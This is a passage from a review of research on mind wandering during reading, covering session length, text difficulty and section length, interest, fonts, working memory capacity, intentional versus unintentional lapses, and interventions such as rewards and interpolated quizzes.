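The groups in the minute-by-minute table read for about half an hour, and extending their lines and curves to two hours gives implausible results. The straight lines predict that the Sherlock Holmes readers would be off task 39 per cent of the time, the non-fiction readers 91 per cent and Smeekens and Kane's readers nearly all the time. The curves for the last two groups bend downwards, and a curve of this type that does so must eventually fall, so they predict that these readers would hardly lapse at all.

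Zanesco and colleagues' results give another reason not to extrapolate these trends to longer sessions, because lapses increased more slowly in longer tasks. In a task of average length, the log-odds of a lapse initially rose by 0.143 a minute, and this rate was 0.004 lower for each extra minute of task length. In a task 20 minutes longer than average, the initial increase would therefore be about 0.063 a minute. People may pace themselves when they know that a task is long, or researchers may choose more bearable tasks for long sessions. Either way, applying a slope measured over half an hour to a three-hour session will probably overestimate the number of lapses.

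The best evidence on longer sessions comes from Schad and colleagues' experiment, in which students read for two and three-quarter hours. After correcting for the students' growing reluctance to press the key, the researchers found them about as good at telling errors from normal text in the second half as in the first. An increase like the one from 14 to 46 per cent over eight Wikipedia passages should have shown up clearly, unless most of it happened in the first half-hour and then levelled off, as the curves for shorter sessions suggest it might have.

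The experiments also leave out much of what people do when they read for hours by choice, such as taking breaks, rereading, putting down a dull book or skipping to the part they need. Forrin and colleagues acknowledge that students are probably less motivated to read educational texts in a laboratory than for a class, so lapses may increase more slowly when readers have their own reasons to continue. Someone who has to finish a long, tedious document has fewer of these freedoms, and the laboratory figures may describe that reader's first half-hour better than an evening with a novel.

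## Text difficulty, interest and boredom

Lapses increase faster during some texts than others, and researchers have mostly studied difficulty as a possible reason. On many laboratory tasks, people's minds wander less when the work gets harder, as the executive-resource theory predicts. The doctoral thesis *How Reading Difficulty Influences Mind-Wandering* (Forrin, 2016) cites an experiment by Forster and Lavie that showed this for detecting letters. In most reading experiments, however, harder texts have produced more lapses.

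### Easy and hard versions of the same passage

Feng and others took eight passages of about 260 words from a standardised reading test and wrote an easier version of each, with simpler sentences and more common words. Eighty students read four hard and four easy passages one sentence at a time, without being able to go back. When probed about whether their minds had wandered during the sentence they had just read, they said yes 42 per cent of the time in the hard versions and 36 per cent in the easy ones.

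Each probe followed a sentence that answered a comprehension question, so the researchers could match each lapse to a specific answer. In hard passages, a lapse cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.87. In easy passages, lapses made only a small difference, which could have been due to chance. Someone who drifts during an easy passage can perhaps work out the missed sentence from the ones around it.

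Feng and others attributed the extra lapses to the difficulty of building a situation model, a coherent mental picture of what the text describes. Readers of a hard text have to supply more of the connections between sentences themselves. If a history book says that a siege succeeded because the harbour froze, a reader who does not know that the town's food came by sea will not understand why. Each gap like this makes the next sentence harder to fit in, and readers without a coherent picture are more easily distracted by other thoughts.

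The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody measured the students' situation models. The students answered 62 per cent of questions correctly for easy texts and 56 per cent for hard ones, but the difference was not significant. Each probe also asked about a single sentence, and hard sentences took 7.2 seconds to read on average, compared with 5.6 for easy ones, so readers had more time to drift during a hard sentence. Total reading times were similar for the two sets of passages, but this does not remove the difference for single sentences.

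### A steady rise across five levels

In *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty*, students read non-fiction texts at five levels of difficulty, from articles for children to articles for academics. The researchers predicted a U-shaped pattern, in which readers' minds would wander during very easy texts because they had attention to spare, and during very hard ones because the texts would no longer seem worth the effort.

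Lapses instead rose steadily with difficulty, and each step up multiplied their odds by 1.29. Using their model, the researchers estimated that a typical reader would be off task about 27 per cent of the time during the easiest texts and about 50 per cent during the hardest. This gap is much wider than the one Feng and others found, partly because these texts ranged from about the sixth to the sixteenth grade of American schooling, while the two versions in the earlier experiment were only two grades apart.

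An article for children differs from an academic paper in more than difficulty, which weakens this design. On a five-point scale, the students rated the two easiest texts 3.6 for interest on average and the two hardest 2.2. Their minds may have wandered because the hard texts were dull.

### Long sentences on the screen

Researchers usually grade texts with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader would need to have reached:

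grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with long sentences counts as hard. It also puts more words on the screen when a computer shows one sentence at a time. Forrin suspected that the amount of text on the screen, rather than its difficulty, caused the extra lapses in attention.

He tested this with Wikipedia passages of about 515 words, each in a grade 9 and a grade 17 version with the same content. Sentences averaged 12.5 words in the easy versions and 30.4 in the hard ones, which by the formula accounts for about seven of the eight grades between them. Forrin, Risko and Smilek (2019) published the main experiments in *On the relation between reading difficulty and mind-wandering*, and the thesis reports them in more detail.

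| How the passages appeared | Students | Words per screen, easy and hard | Lapses, easy | Lapses, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence at a time | 155 | 13 and 30 | 33% | 43% |
| One page at a time | 163 | 257 and 257 | 29% | 29% |
| One sentence at a time, repeated | 98 | 13 and 30 | 28% | 40% |
| One page at a time, repeated | 99 | 257 and 257 | 28% | 28% |
| Easy sentences grouped to match hard ones | 99 | 30 and 30 | 35% | 38% |

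Hard passages produced significantly more lapses only when they also had more words on each screen. Forrin then gave 50 students only the easy passages, with either 13 or 30 words on each screen. Their minds wandered at 27 per cent of probes with the shorter sections and 40 per cent with the longer ones, a slightly larger difference than any the hard passages had produced. Another 53 students saw sections of 13, 30 and 257 words, and their minds wandered at 26, 33 and 46 per cent of probes respectively. The later experiment by Forrin and colleagues, which distinguished intentional from unintentional lapses, used the same 13- and 30-word sections.

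Longer sections do not always lead to more mind wandering. In the repeated experiment, students' minds wandered at 28 per cent of probes when they read hard passages a page at a time, compared with 40 per cent for students who read them a sentence at a time, although a page held more than eight times as many words. Forrin suggests that people judge a section's length by comparing it with others they have seen. If so, section length should affect only people who see both long and short sections.

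Forrin tested this with another 192 students. Among those who read both full pages and single sentences, attention lapsed at 30 per cent of probes with full pages and 23 per cent with single sentences. Among students who saw only one format, the rates were 30 per cent for full pages and 31 per cent for single sentences. The pattern matched his prediction, but the difference between the two designs was not statistically significant. It still suggests caution about cutting a document into small pieces to keep people's attention, since readers who see only small pieces may soon stop finding them short.

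### How much of the effect is left

Forrin, Risko and Smilek conclude that longer sections "partially" drive the effect of difficulty, though in their own experiments longer sections account for most of it. When both versions had 30 words on a screen, hard passages still produced 2.5 percentage points more lapses, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. They also cite an experiment by Mills and others with 60 words on every screen, in which readers' minds wandered at 30.5 per cent of probes in hard texts and 27.8 per cent in easy ones, a small but reliable difference. Mills and others had also altered features of the texts deeper than sentence length.

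It is harder to say how much of the original result is due to section length. Forrin calculated that the hard sentences used by Feng and others averaged 19.5 words and the easy ones 14.6, a gap of about five words. In his own work, a gap of 18 words produced 10 to 12 points more lapses. If the effect were proportional to the gap, five words would produce about 3 points, half of the 6 points that Feng and others found. But nobody has tested whether it is proportional, and a few extra words may matter more when the sections are short.

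Section length cannot explain the steady rise across five levels, because the first two pages of each text held about 400 words at every level. It also cannot easily explain results from people reading in a foreign language.

*Mind wandering during first- and foreign-language reading* (2026) describes four studies in which people read one text of about 1,050 words in their native language and another in a foreign one. The researchers varied which text appeared in which language, showed one sentence at a time, and interrupted each text with four probes. The table covers people whose vocabulary was clearly smaller in the foreign language, and the percentages come from converting the researchers' log-odds estimates.

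| Native language | Foreign language | Readers | Lapses, native | Lapses, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | English | 41 | 31% | 49% |
| French | English | 30 | 26% | 39% |
| English | German | 61 | 28% | 42% |
| German | French | 66 | 21% | 39% |

English and German each appear in the table as both the native and the foreign language. Germans lapsed more in English than in German, so the results can't be explained by German sentences looking longer on the screen. In the first two studies, the researchers also tested people with similar vocabularies in both languages and found no significant difference in lapses between languages. These results are the best evidence that difficulty itself increases lapses, at least when readers don't know enough words to follow the text.

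The researchers also asked whether the foreign text led to lapses because it felt hard. In the first two studies, people with smaller foreign vocabularies rated the text as more difficult, and these ratings statistically explained about a third of the relationship between vocabulary and lapses in the first study and about half in the second. In the other two studies, the ratings explained none of it. The researchers suggest that those readers were too busy decoding words to judge how hard the text was, but they did not test this, and vocabulary was not reliably related to lapses in those two studies.

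### Whether interest explains the effect

If people drift during hard texts because they find them dull, difficulty should stop predicting lapses once researchers control for interest. This happened in the experiment with five levels. Difficulty correlated at 0.16 with lapses and at −0.36 with interest, and interest correlated at −0.39 with lapses. Multiplying the last two figures gives 0.14, so interest alone could produce nearly all of the correlation between difficulty and lapses. In the researchers' full model, the effect of difficulty fell to zero, while each extra point of interest more than halved the odds of a lapse. They cite a similar result by Soemer and Schiefele, who found that interest fully accounted for the effect of difficulty.

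Forrin's data suggest a smaller role. For each student, he calculated how far lapses and ratings differed between hard and easy passages, and fitted an equation:

difference in lapses = a + b × difference in rated difficulty + c × difference in rated interest

In the two experiments with single sentences, hard passages produced 10 and 12 percentage points more lapses than easy ones. For a student who found both kinds of passage equally difficult and equally interesting, the expected differences were 5 and 9 points. The ratings therefore explain about half of the effect in the first experiment and a quarter in the second. Students' actual feelings of difficulty and interest may explain more, because the rough ratings capture only part of them.

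Interest still mattered for individual readers. In most of the experiments, students lapsed about 5 to 8 percentage points more often on a passage they rated one point less interesting on a scale of 0 to 10. After Forrin controlled for interest, rated difficulty added little in any experiment but the first.

Participants gave all these ratings after reading, so lapses in attention may have made the passages seem dull, as Forrin acknowledges. A better test establishes people's interest before they begin reading.

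Fulmer and others had college students read summaries of several texts and rank them by preference. The students then read an easy or a difficult version of each text. Their minds wandered most during easy texts on topics they had ranked low, which fits the executive-resource theory, because a dull, easy text leaves readers both the capacity and the motive to think about something else. In the five-level experiment, by contrast, difficulty mattered only for texts that people found very interesting. The researchers warn that they had not planned this analysis and that the result disappeared when they used the students' own ratings of difficulty. The difficulty levels in that experiment were also much further apart than in the study by Fulmer and others, where the two versions differed by only two grades.

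Older evidence on interest is mixed too. In 1989, Giambra and Grodsky found that people's minds wandered less during passages that interested them, while the passages' difficulty made no difference. According to Forrin, a follow-up by the same pair found no significant effect of interest.

### Dull texts and awkward fonts

A bored person lacks interest and also wants to be doing something else. Forrin and the researchers who used five levels asked about interest, so their evidence on boredom is indirect. Under the opportunity cost model, readers should lapse more during a dull text because it offers little reward. But researchers can't easily tell whether dullness causes lapses unless they can make a text less appealing without changing its words.

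*Demotivated, but still attentive* (Tietz, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a text's font affects lapses of attention. In the study, 151 people, nearly all students, read a German article on evolution of about 2,800 words in black Arial, smaller grey Comic Sans or an ornate grey script. Faber and others had earlier found fewer lapses with grey Comic Sans than with black Arial, perhaps because a slightly awkward font makes readers concentrate. Tietz and colleagues expected the same result, but thought the script would be so hard to read that lapses would increase.

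| Average per reader | Arial | Comic Sans | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses at probes | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Correct answers | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| Interest in the activity, from 1 to 6 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Neither prediction held. The font had no significant effect on lapses or comprehension, and further analyses strongly favoured no effect over the predicted effects. It did reduce motivation, and interest was lower with both awkward fonts. People who enjoyed the task less therefore stayed focused about as well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that interest alone determines how often people's minds wander. The loss of interest may have been too small to matter, or people may have disliked the look of the page but stayed just as curious about evolution.

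### Measuring difficulty with language models

Grading a text by the length of its words and sentences misses much of what makes it hard. "The ship sailed past the harbour" and "the ship sailed past the sandwich" get nearly the same grade. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to estimate which word comes next, can tell them apart. *Text difficulty modulates the surprisal effect in self-paced reading* defines a word's surprisal as the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

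surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

With logarithms to base 2, a word that had a one-in-two chance of coming next has a surprisal of 1, and a word that had a one-in-a-thousand chance has a surprisal of about 10. Researchers can calculate surprisal for every word of a long text to find its difficult places as well as its average difficulty.

People take longer to read surprising words. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* reports that reading time rose by about 2.1 per cent for each standard deviation increase in surprisal. The rise was smaller when people did a memory task while reading, presumably because they had less capacity left for predicting words or fitting them into the context.

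These results concern reading time, but they suggest a test for mind wandering. If a daydream takes up the same capacity as a memory task, surprising words should slow readers less during a lapse, as rare words do. Researchers could also check whether lapses tend to begin just after a run of surprising words, as the situation-model explanation implies. That would be better evidence than a difference between whole texts, because the reader, text, topic and number of words on the screen would all stay the same.

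## Differences between readers: working memory, motivation and intention

Readers lapse at different rates even when they read the same text. In *How the stimulus influences mind wandering in semantically rich task contexts* (Faber and D'Mello, 2018), 88 students spent 20 minutes reading a science book about soap bubbles and 20 minutes watching a French film, and pressed a key whenever they caught themselves zoning out. They pressed it 10.8 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so 5 presses and 17 were both fairly typical. Some of this spread probably reflects how readily people notice their lapses, but studies using probes also find lasting differences. In McVay and Kane (2012), students whose minds wandered often during one task tended to drift during others, whether or not the task involved reading.

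### Measuring working memory capacity

Burgoyne et al. describe a 1980 study in which Daneman and Carpenter found that the number of digits or words people could repeat did not predict how well they understood what they read. Tests that made people process sentences and remember words at the same time did predict it. Burgoyne et al. take this as early evidence that the important ability is controlling attention well enough to manage both tasks. However, both tasks used language, so people with good language skills might have done well on these tests and the comprehension test for that reason alone.

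Researchers now use several span tests with different material. *Working memory capacity does not always support future-oriented mind wandering* (McVay, Unsworth and colleagues, 2013) describes three. In operation span, a person judges whether an equation such as (4 + 2) × 3 = 18 is correct, then sees a letter to remember. After three to seven rounds of this, they pick out the letters in order. Each person does three sets of each length, so a perfect score is 75 letters. Reading span replaces the equations with sentences that are either sensible or nonsensical. Symmetry span uses no language or arithmetic. People remember the positions of red squares in a grid while judging whether patterns are symmetrical.

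The computer sets a deadline for judging each sum, based on the person's speed in practice, which leaves little time to rehearse the letters. Researchers also discard the scores of people who judge fewer than 85 per cent of the sums correctly, since they may have ignored the sums to concentrate on the letters.

### From capacity to comprehension

If weak executive control causes mind wandering, people with low capacity should lapse more and therefore understand less. McVay and Kane tested this on 242 students at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. Over three 90-minute sessions, the students did the three span tests, several tests of attention and seven comprehension tasks with long and short passages of fiction and non-fiction.

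Thought probes interrupted four of the tasks. Students answered 20 probes while reading the first five chapters of *War and Peace*, about 8,000 words, and six while reading a journal article about media bias on paper. They answered 36 in each of two attention tasks. At each probe, students chose what they had just been thinking about from six options: the text, how well they understood it, a memory, the future, their current state, or something else. McVay and Kane counted the last four as lapses, so worrying about not understanding the text counted as being on task.

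Students with lower working memory capacity reported more lapses of attention and understood less. These lapses statistically explained only part of the link between capacity and comprehension.

Unsworth and McMillan (2013) found the same in *Mind wandering and reading comprehension*. They gave 150 students at the University of Oregon the same span tests, then had them read about half of the first chapter of a political science textbook, with six probes during the reading. They also measured the students' interest in the topic, their experience with it and their motivation to do well.

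Each span score reflects working memory capacity plus skill specific to the test, such as quick arithmetic. Unsworth and McMillan used factor analysis to estimate what the three scores had in common, and treated that as the person's capacity. They did the same for lapses, splitting the six probes into two groups of three and estimating what the groups shared.

They then drew a diagram of arrows showing which factors they assumed to influence which others. One arrow might run from capacity to lapses and another from lapses to comprehension. A computer finds the number for each arrow that best reproduces the correlations in the data. The number gives the expected difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on that factor but are equal on the others. Multiplying the numbers along a route gives the size of an indirect effect:

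effect of capacity through lapses = (capacity → lapses) × (lapses → comprehension)

Working memory capacity, interest and motivation all predicted how often students' minds wandered. All three also predicted comprehension, as did experience of the topic. Interest and motivation mattered independently of capacity.

Soemer and Schiefele (2020), in *Working memory capacity and (in)voluntary mind wandering*, had 180 students in Potsdam take two span tests and read three texts of about 900 to 1,300 words, on global airflows, stock market bubbles and how people store knowledge. Probes distinguished intentional from unintentional mind wandering. In their model, one standard deviation more working memory capacity went with 0.11 standard deviations less intentional mind wandering, and one standard deviation more intentional mind wandering went with 0.28 standard deviations lower comprehension. Multiplying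 the two gives the effect of capacity on comprehension through intentional mind wandering, about 0.03 standard deviations.

| Route to comprehension | From capacity | From interest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Through intentional lapses | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Through unintentional lapses | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Share that runs through lapses | about 19% | about 35% |

Mind wandering therefore accounted for about a fifth of the link between capacity and comprehension. The rest presumably reflects other advantages, such as remembering the start of an argument when reaching its end. Capacity accounted for less than 3 per cent of the differences between students in either kind of lapse, while interest accounted for about 10 per cent of the differences in intentional lapses and 8 per cent in unintentional ones. The students rated their interest only after reading, however, so the link between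 interest and lapses may partly reflect the effect of lapses on interest.

### What the correlations leave open

The researchers chose the direction of the arrows in these models because it made sense to them, and the correlations do not confirm it. In a simple model with only capacity, lapses and comprehension, an arrow from comprehension to lapses would reproduce the correlations exactly as well as an arrow from lapses to comprehension.

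The claim that low working memory capacity causes lapses of attention has a similar problem, since lapses during a span test lower the score. Mrazek et al. (2012), in *Role of mind wandering in measures of general aptitude*, argue that their results raise doubts about attributing the whole relationship to failures of control that come before the lapses. People who often daydream could score lower on span tests, lapse more while reading and understand less of the text, even if their underlying capacity were normal.

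Other researchers question how much attention control explains differences between readers. *Relationships between mind wandering and attentional control abilities* (2014) concludes that mind wandering is not entirely a failure to keep attention on a task, and that poor attention control explains distraction by outside events, such as noise, better than it explains mind wandering. In a doctoral dissertation, Spillers (2017) found that the ability to retrieve information from long-term memory predicted reading comprehension, but attention control did not. This could explain why much of the effect of working memory capacity on comprehension does not come from lapses of attention.

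*Low working memory capacity is only spuriously related to poor reading comprehension* (Van Dyke, Johns and Kukona, 2014) argues that capacity and comprehension are related only because both are related to something else. For example, people with large vocabularies might do better on both kinds of test. By contrast, the education review *Working Memory and Instructional Fit* describes capacity as a strong predictor of comprehension even after researchers control for verbal ability, decoding skill and attention. The disagreement may depend on which skills researchers measure, and how well, since controlling for a rough vocabulary test removes only part of the influence of vocabulary.

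An experiment that improved people's working memory and then tested whether their attention lapsed less often would be better evidence than any of these models. The correlations are still useful for deciding which explanations to take seriously. They also show that a working memory span test would poorly predict which readers' minds will wander.

### When capacity matters

The relationship between working memory capacity and mind wandering depends on what people are doing. In *For Whom the Mind Wanders, and When*, Kane, Brown and others (2007) gave 124 students handheld computers that prompted them eight times a day for a week to report their thoughts and what they were doing. Students with higher capacity kept their minds on the activity better when it took concentration and effort, but capacity made no difference during undemanding activities. *The contribution of latent factors of executive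 functioning to mind wandering* describes a later study with a similar result. Capacity did not predict people's overall rate of mind wandering in daily life, but people with higher capacity reduced their mind wandering more as they tried harder to concentrate.

McVay and Kane found the same thing in the laboratory. In the sustained attention to response task, which requires a response on most trials, people with low working memory capacity usually make more mistakes and report more lapses. When McVay and Kane reversed the task so that most trials required no response, people had no habit to resist, and capacity predicted neither mistakes nor lapses. High capacity may therefore help someone follow a difficult contract without making them more attentive to an easy novel.

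Baird and others argued that working memory capacity also affects what people daydream about. They gave 47 people an easy task and found that the off-task thoughts of those with higher capacity were more often about the future. This fits the idea that mind wandering uses executive resources, since imagining a future event takes more mental work than recalling a past one. McVay and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Greensboro and Oregon data and found weak correlations, mostly in the opposite direction. They suggest that Baird's result may be a fluke from a small sample or may hold only for easy tasks. In demanding reading, at least, there's no sign that people with higher capacity think more about the future.

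### Motivation as a trait and as a state

Motivation can mean a lasting disposition to work hard or a wish to do well on the current task. Unsworth and McMillan measured motivation for the task, and it predicted lapses. A reader might be highly motivated to read a report about their own pension but not one about someone else's. Interest also varies from text to text, which is one reason a person's lapse rate on one text does not reliably predict their rate on the next.

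Some motivation may be a stable trait related to working memory capacity. Soemer and Schiefele cite research in which people with low capacity had less confidence in their abilities, and suggest that such people may pay less attention to a hard text because they do not expect to do well. If so, discouragement explains part of what looks like weak control of attention. However, Kane and others found in their week-long study that capacity was unrelated to how much boredom, stress and similar states affected a person's mind wandering.

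It is also unclear how motivation affects mind wandering. *The role of focus back effort* discusses the possibility that motivated people try harder to pay attention to the task. They might drift as often as anyone else but return sooner. Probes alone can't distinguish fewer lapses from shorter ones. Lower motivation also doesn't always mean more lapses. In a study by Tietz and colleagues, awkward fonts made readers less motivated but didn't make their minds wander more.

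### Older readers

Older adults report less mind wandering than young ones, perhaps only because they notice it less or are more reluctant to admit it. Frank and colleagues tested this by comparing young and older readers in their *War and Peace* experiment. In both groups, eye movements predicted the answers to probes.

This is good evidence that older readers who say their minds were wandering are right. It is weaker evidence that they report all their lapses. Even if they missed half, so that some recordings labelled as attentive reading contained lapses, the two sets of recordings would still differ. A stricter test would check whether older people's eye movements look more like those of mind wandering than young people's do when both groups say they are on task, but this is hard because eye movements change with age anyway.

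The young and older readers in these experiments may also differ in motivation. Many of the young readers are students earning course credit, while older volunteers may have come because the research interested them. If so, their greater motivation could account for much of the difference between the age groups. It is also uncertain whether lapses reduce comprehension as much in older readers, because the 25 papers behind the average correlation of −0.21 between lapses and comprehension included no adults over 40.

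### Lapses that readers choose

Researchers separate intentional from unintentional lapses of attention by explaining the difference to readers before they start and offering both as answers to each probe. Soemer and Schiefele worded the two answers as thinking "voluntarily" or "involuntarily" about something unrelated to the text.

| Activity | Unintentional | Intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Three expository texts (Soemer and Schiefele) | 27% | 13% |
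| Wikipedia passages (Forrin and colleagues) | 22% | 12% |
| University lectures (Wammes and others) | 14% | 19% |

About a third of lapses during reading were intentional, compared with more than half during lectures. The share depends heavily on the setting. In Robison and Unsworth's laboratory attention tasks, people reported intentional lapses at only 2 to 4 per cent of probes.

The main argument for distinguishing intentional from unintentional mind wandering is that they respond to different things. Seli, Risko and Smilek (2016) gave people easy and difficult versions of the sustained attention to response task. Intentional lapses were more common in the easy version, and unintentional ones in the difficult version. A probe that didn't separate the two could have shown little change, though people were drifting for different reasons. Seli and others also found that less motivated people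 had more intentional lapses but not more unintentional ones. Robison and Unsworth replicated this, and found that unintentional lapses were more common in people who were less alert.

Phillips and colleagues (2016) found that people's minds wandered more when they read a text for a second time, and that only intentional mind wandering increased. Someone who already knows how a chapter goes may reasonably decide that it no longer needs full attention. That would be a problem for students who reread to study, because they may be choosing to ignore passages they failed to understand.

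Until recently, working memory capacity also seemed to distinguish intentional from unintentional lapses, because several studies had found a significant link only with the unintentional kind. Soemer and Schiefele argue that these studies could easily have missed a link with intentional lapses, because some used only one span test and others recorded very few intentional lapses. In their own data, people with low capacity had more of both kinds. They think these people find the text harder, so they give up on parts of it or let an accidental daydream continue. However, the effect on intentional lapses was small, and Soemer and Schiefele had not preregistered their analysis.

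### Doubts about the distinction

Soemer and Schiefele's results can also be read as evidence against separating intentional from unintentional lapses. Working memory capacity predicted both almost equally (coefficients of −0.11 for intentional lapses and −0.13 for unintentional ones). Interest also predicted both, and both harmed comprehension to a similar degree. Forrin and colleagues likewise found that both kinds were associated with worse comprehension. Students scored about 15 percentage points lower on passages where both probes caught an intentional lapse than on those where neither did. The reported difference for unintentional lapses is 1 point, but this is probably a misprint, because the accompanying test statistic implies about 10.

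Some apparent differences may also come from the form of the probe, because a person can give only one answer to each. If a reader is intentionally off task at 5 of 100 probes and drifts unintentionally at 30 per cent of the rest, that makes about 29 unintentional lapses. If the task becomes easier and the reader is intentionally off task at 20 probes, the same 30 per cent of the remaining 80 gives 24. Unintentional lapses seem rarer, although the reader's control has not changed. This could explain part of the opposite trends that Seli, Risko and Smilek found, though it probably couldn't explain a large difference.

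People may not know whether they meant to let their minds wander. They can usually say what they were thinking about, but they may have to infer afterwards whether they chose to, much as Farley found that people partly infer whether they were on task. A bored reader who is caught planning dinner might reason that they must have wanted to stop reading, and answer "intentional". Such reasoning would link low motivation to reports of intentional lapses even if motivation had no effect on what readers chose to do. Other readers may be embarrassed to tell an experimenter that they stopped trying, which could partly explain why intentional lapses are so rarely reported in some laboratories.

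Many lapses are also neither purely accidental nor purely deliberate. Soemer and Schiefele allow that a daydream may start by accident and continue on purpose. A reader who notices a daydream, enjoys it and carries on for another paragraph has to choose one label for the whole episode, and two people answering honestly might choose differently.

In *Can the mind wander intentionally?*, Murray and Krasich argue that psychologists have to give up either their usual definition of mind wandering, as thought unrelated to the current task, or the idea that it can be intentional. A reader who decides to plan dinner has taken up a new task, and thoughts about dinner are related to it. Researchers who study reading can largely avoid the problem by specifying that the task is reading the text, since a reader who plans dinner will miss the paragraph whether or not the planning counts as a new task.

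The re-reading result is harder to dismiss, because people who answered at random would not have reported an increase in only one kind of lapse. But readers' answers could still reflect how much they cared about the text at that moment, rather than a decision to stop attending to it. Researchers could test this by telling readers that certain pages will not be in the comprehension test. If readers really choose when to drift, their intentional lapses should be concentrated on those pages and their unintentional lapses spread more evenly.

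## Questions, incentives and other measures against mindless reading

If some lapses are deliberate, a good enough reason to keep reading should prevent them, while accidental lapses might continue. Giambra made roughly this prediction in 1995. Rewards, instructions and training aim to prevent lapses. Questions can also restore comprehension afterwards by sending readers back to a passage they missed. A measure may prevent lapses but fail to restore comprehension, or the reverse, so it matters whether an experimenter recorded lapses, comprehension or both.

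The US Institute of Education Sciences funded Reichle and Schooler's work on zoning out from 2003 to 2008. Its project summary, *Lapses In Meta-Cognition During Reading*, describes the results of the experiments on teaching as mixed and lists how to reduce lapses, especially at critical points in a text, as a subject for further research.

### Rewards for doing well

Seli, Schacter and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing participant motivation reduces rates of intentional and unintentional mind wandering*, tested Giambra's prediction with the metronome task, in which people press a key in time with tones. They told 101 students that the task would last an hour, but told half of them that they could leave after about 30 minutes, with full course credit, if they performed well enough. The researchers actually let everyone leave after about 30 minutes.

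| Average per student | No offer | Chance to leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional lapses | 26% | 16% |
| Unintentional lapses | 42% | 33% |
| All lapses | 67% | 49% |
| Tones missed | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Motivation, from 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

The total fell by 18 percentage points, or nearly one standard deviation, a large effect. Both kinds of lapse fell by similar amounts, contrary to Giambra's prediction. Seli and colleagues suggest that motivated people concentrate harder on the task, which leaves less opportunity for other thoughts to take over by accident.

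Students offered the chance to leave early had a reason to hide their lapses, so the researchers told them that their answers to probes would not affect whether they could leave. They asked both groups to answer honestly. The students with the offer also kept time more steadily, but this does little to confirm their reports, because steadiness was unrelated to mind wandering in this experiment. They missed fewer tones as well, which was linked to fewer intentional lapses but not to fewer unintentional ones.

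The result fits the opportunity cost model, in which people withdraw effort when a task offers too little in return. But the students knew about the offer from the start, so the experiment does not show whether a reward can restore attention that has already declined. The task also required no comprehension. A reader who can leave early might skim to the end, unless the reward depends on a comprehension test.

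Seli and colleagues cite one other experiment, in which paying people for good performance on a laboratory task reduced their mind wandering. In the closest attempt with readers, Steindorf and Rummel warned them of a hard comprehension test, but the warning had no effect. Perhaps volunteers have little reason to try harder when a test has no consequences.

### Paying readers to notice their lapses

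Readers who quickly notice that their mind has wandered can go back and reread. In *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering*, Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler (2015) tried to encourage such noticing by paying people to report their own lapses. To discourage false reports, they built a fake eye tracker and told participants that it could detect mind wandering.

Participants read a children's story one word at a time and pressed a key whenever they caught their minds wandering. They also answered 12 probes and pressed another key when the story turned into gibberish, which it did 28 times. A control group was not told about the eye tracker. A second group believed it was monitoring them but received no bonus. A third group could earn up to $5 for accurate reports and would lose points for false ones. A fourth group was offered the same bonus, with extra points for catching more of their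 lapses before a probe did.

The researchers expected the fourth group to catch the most lapses, but their planned comparison with the other three groups found no significant difference. Readers paid for accuracy caught the most, about five more per person than the control group, and readers paid for extra catches did about as well. The claim that payment helps people notice lapses therefore rests mainly on a comparison that the researchers chose after seeing the results.

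Readers might have reported more lapses because they applied a looser standard. How often they missed the gibberish is a partial check on this. Among people paid for accuracy, those who caught more of their own lapses also missed more gibberish (a correlation of 0.75), as expected if the reports were genuine. The correlation was 0.53 among people paid to catch more lapses. The difference was not significant, but Zedelius and colleagues suspect that eager readers in that group began to report thoughts that hardly counted as lapses.

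Payment did not help people detect gibberish. On average, the control group missed 0.7 of the 28 passages, the group paid for accuracy missed 1.2 and the group paid for extra catches missed 1.7. These differences could be due to chance. The test had little room to show an improvement, because the story was written for seven-year-olds and the gibberish continued for up to five sentences. Readers also couldn't turn back to recover what they had missed when they noticed a lapse. Zedelius and colleagues expect payment to help on ordinary pages, where readers can turn back. They report an average comprehension score of 80 per cent but do not compare the groups' scores.

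### A rule to follow while reading

Instructing readers is cheaper than paying them. In *Can I get me out of my head?*, Sanders, Wang and colleagues (2016) had students read, on paper, two passages of about 1,000 words from Bill Bryson's popular science book. They told one group to stop and refocus whenever their minds wandered, told another to summarise each paragraph at its end and relate it to the next, and gave a third no rule. Before the reading, half the students judged whether a list of adjectives described themselves, which the researchers expected to make mind wandering more likely. The other half judged whether the adjectives described David Cameron, then the British prime minister.

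The rules made a difference only to students who had been thinking about themselves. Among them, those told to watch for lapses reported better focus but understood less than those told to link paragraphs. Linking paragraphs did not change how much their minds wandered. Fewer reported lapses therefore need not mean better comprehension. Watching one's own thoughts is a second task, and it may take attention from the text.

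The evidence is weak, though, because each combination of rule and adjectives had only 16 students and the difference in comprehension narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Students who linked paragraphs did not understand significantly more than those with no rule, so the experiment doesn't show that either rule improves on ordinary reading. The group with no rule was not reading quite normally, because the instructions told everyone to notice when their minds wandered and return to the text.

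The analysis of comprehension also held the amount of mind wandering constant. If watching for lapses helped people focus on the text, this adjustment removed that benefit and left only the harm from monitoring themselves. The rule may therefore have harmed comprehension less overall than the comparison suggests.

### Tests between sections

Teachers can also interrupt a lesson with short quizzes, which psychologists call interpolated tests. When Szpunar, Khan and Schacter (2013) tried this with video lectures, the rate of mind wandering fell from about 40 to about 20 per cent. Tests between sections can also improve scores on a later comprehension test, partly because retrieving information from memory is an effective way to learn it.

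Some of the benefit of quizzes during lectures should transfer to reading. People who expect a quiz at the end of each section have a reason to pay attention whether they are watching or reading, and the quiz shows them what they have missed. A lecture keeps going when a viewer's mind wanders, but readers set their own pace and can go back to what they missed as soon as they fail a quiz. However, readers who know the questions in advance may look only for the answers.

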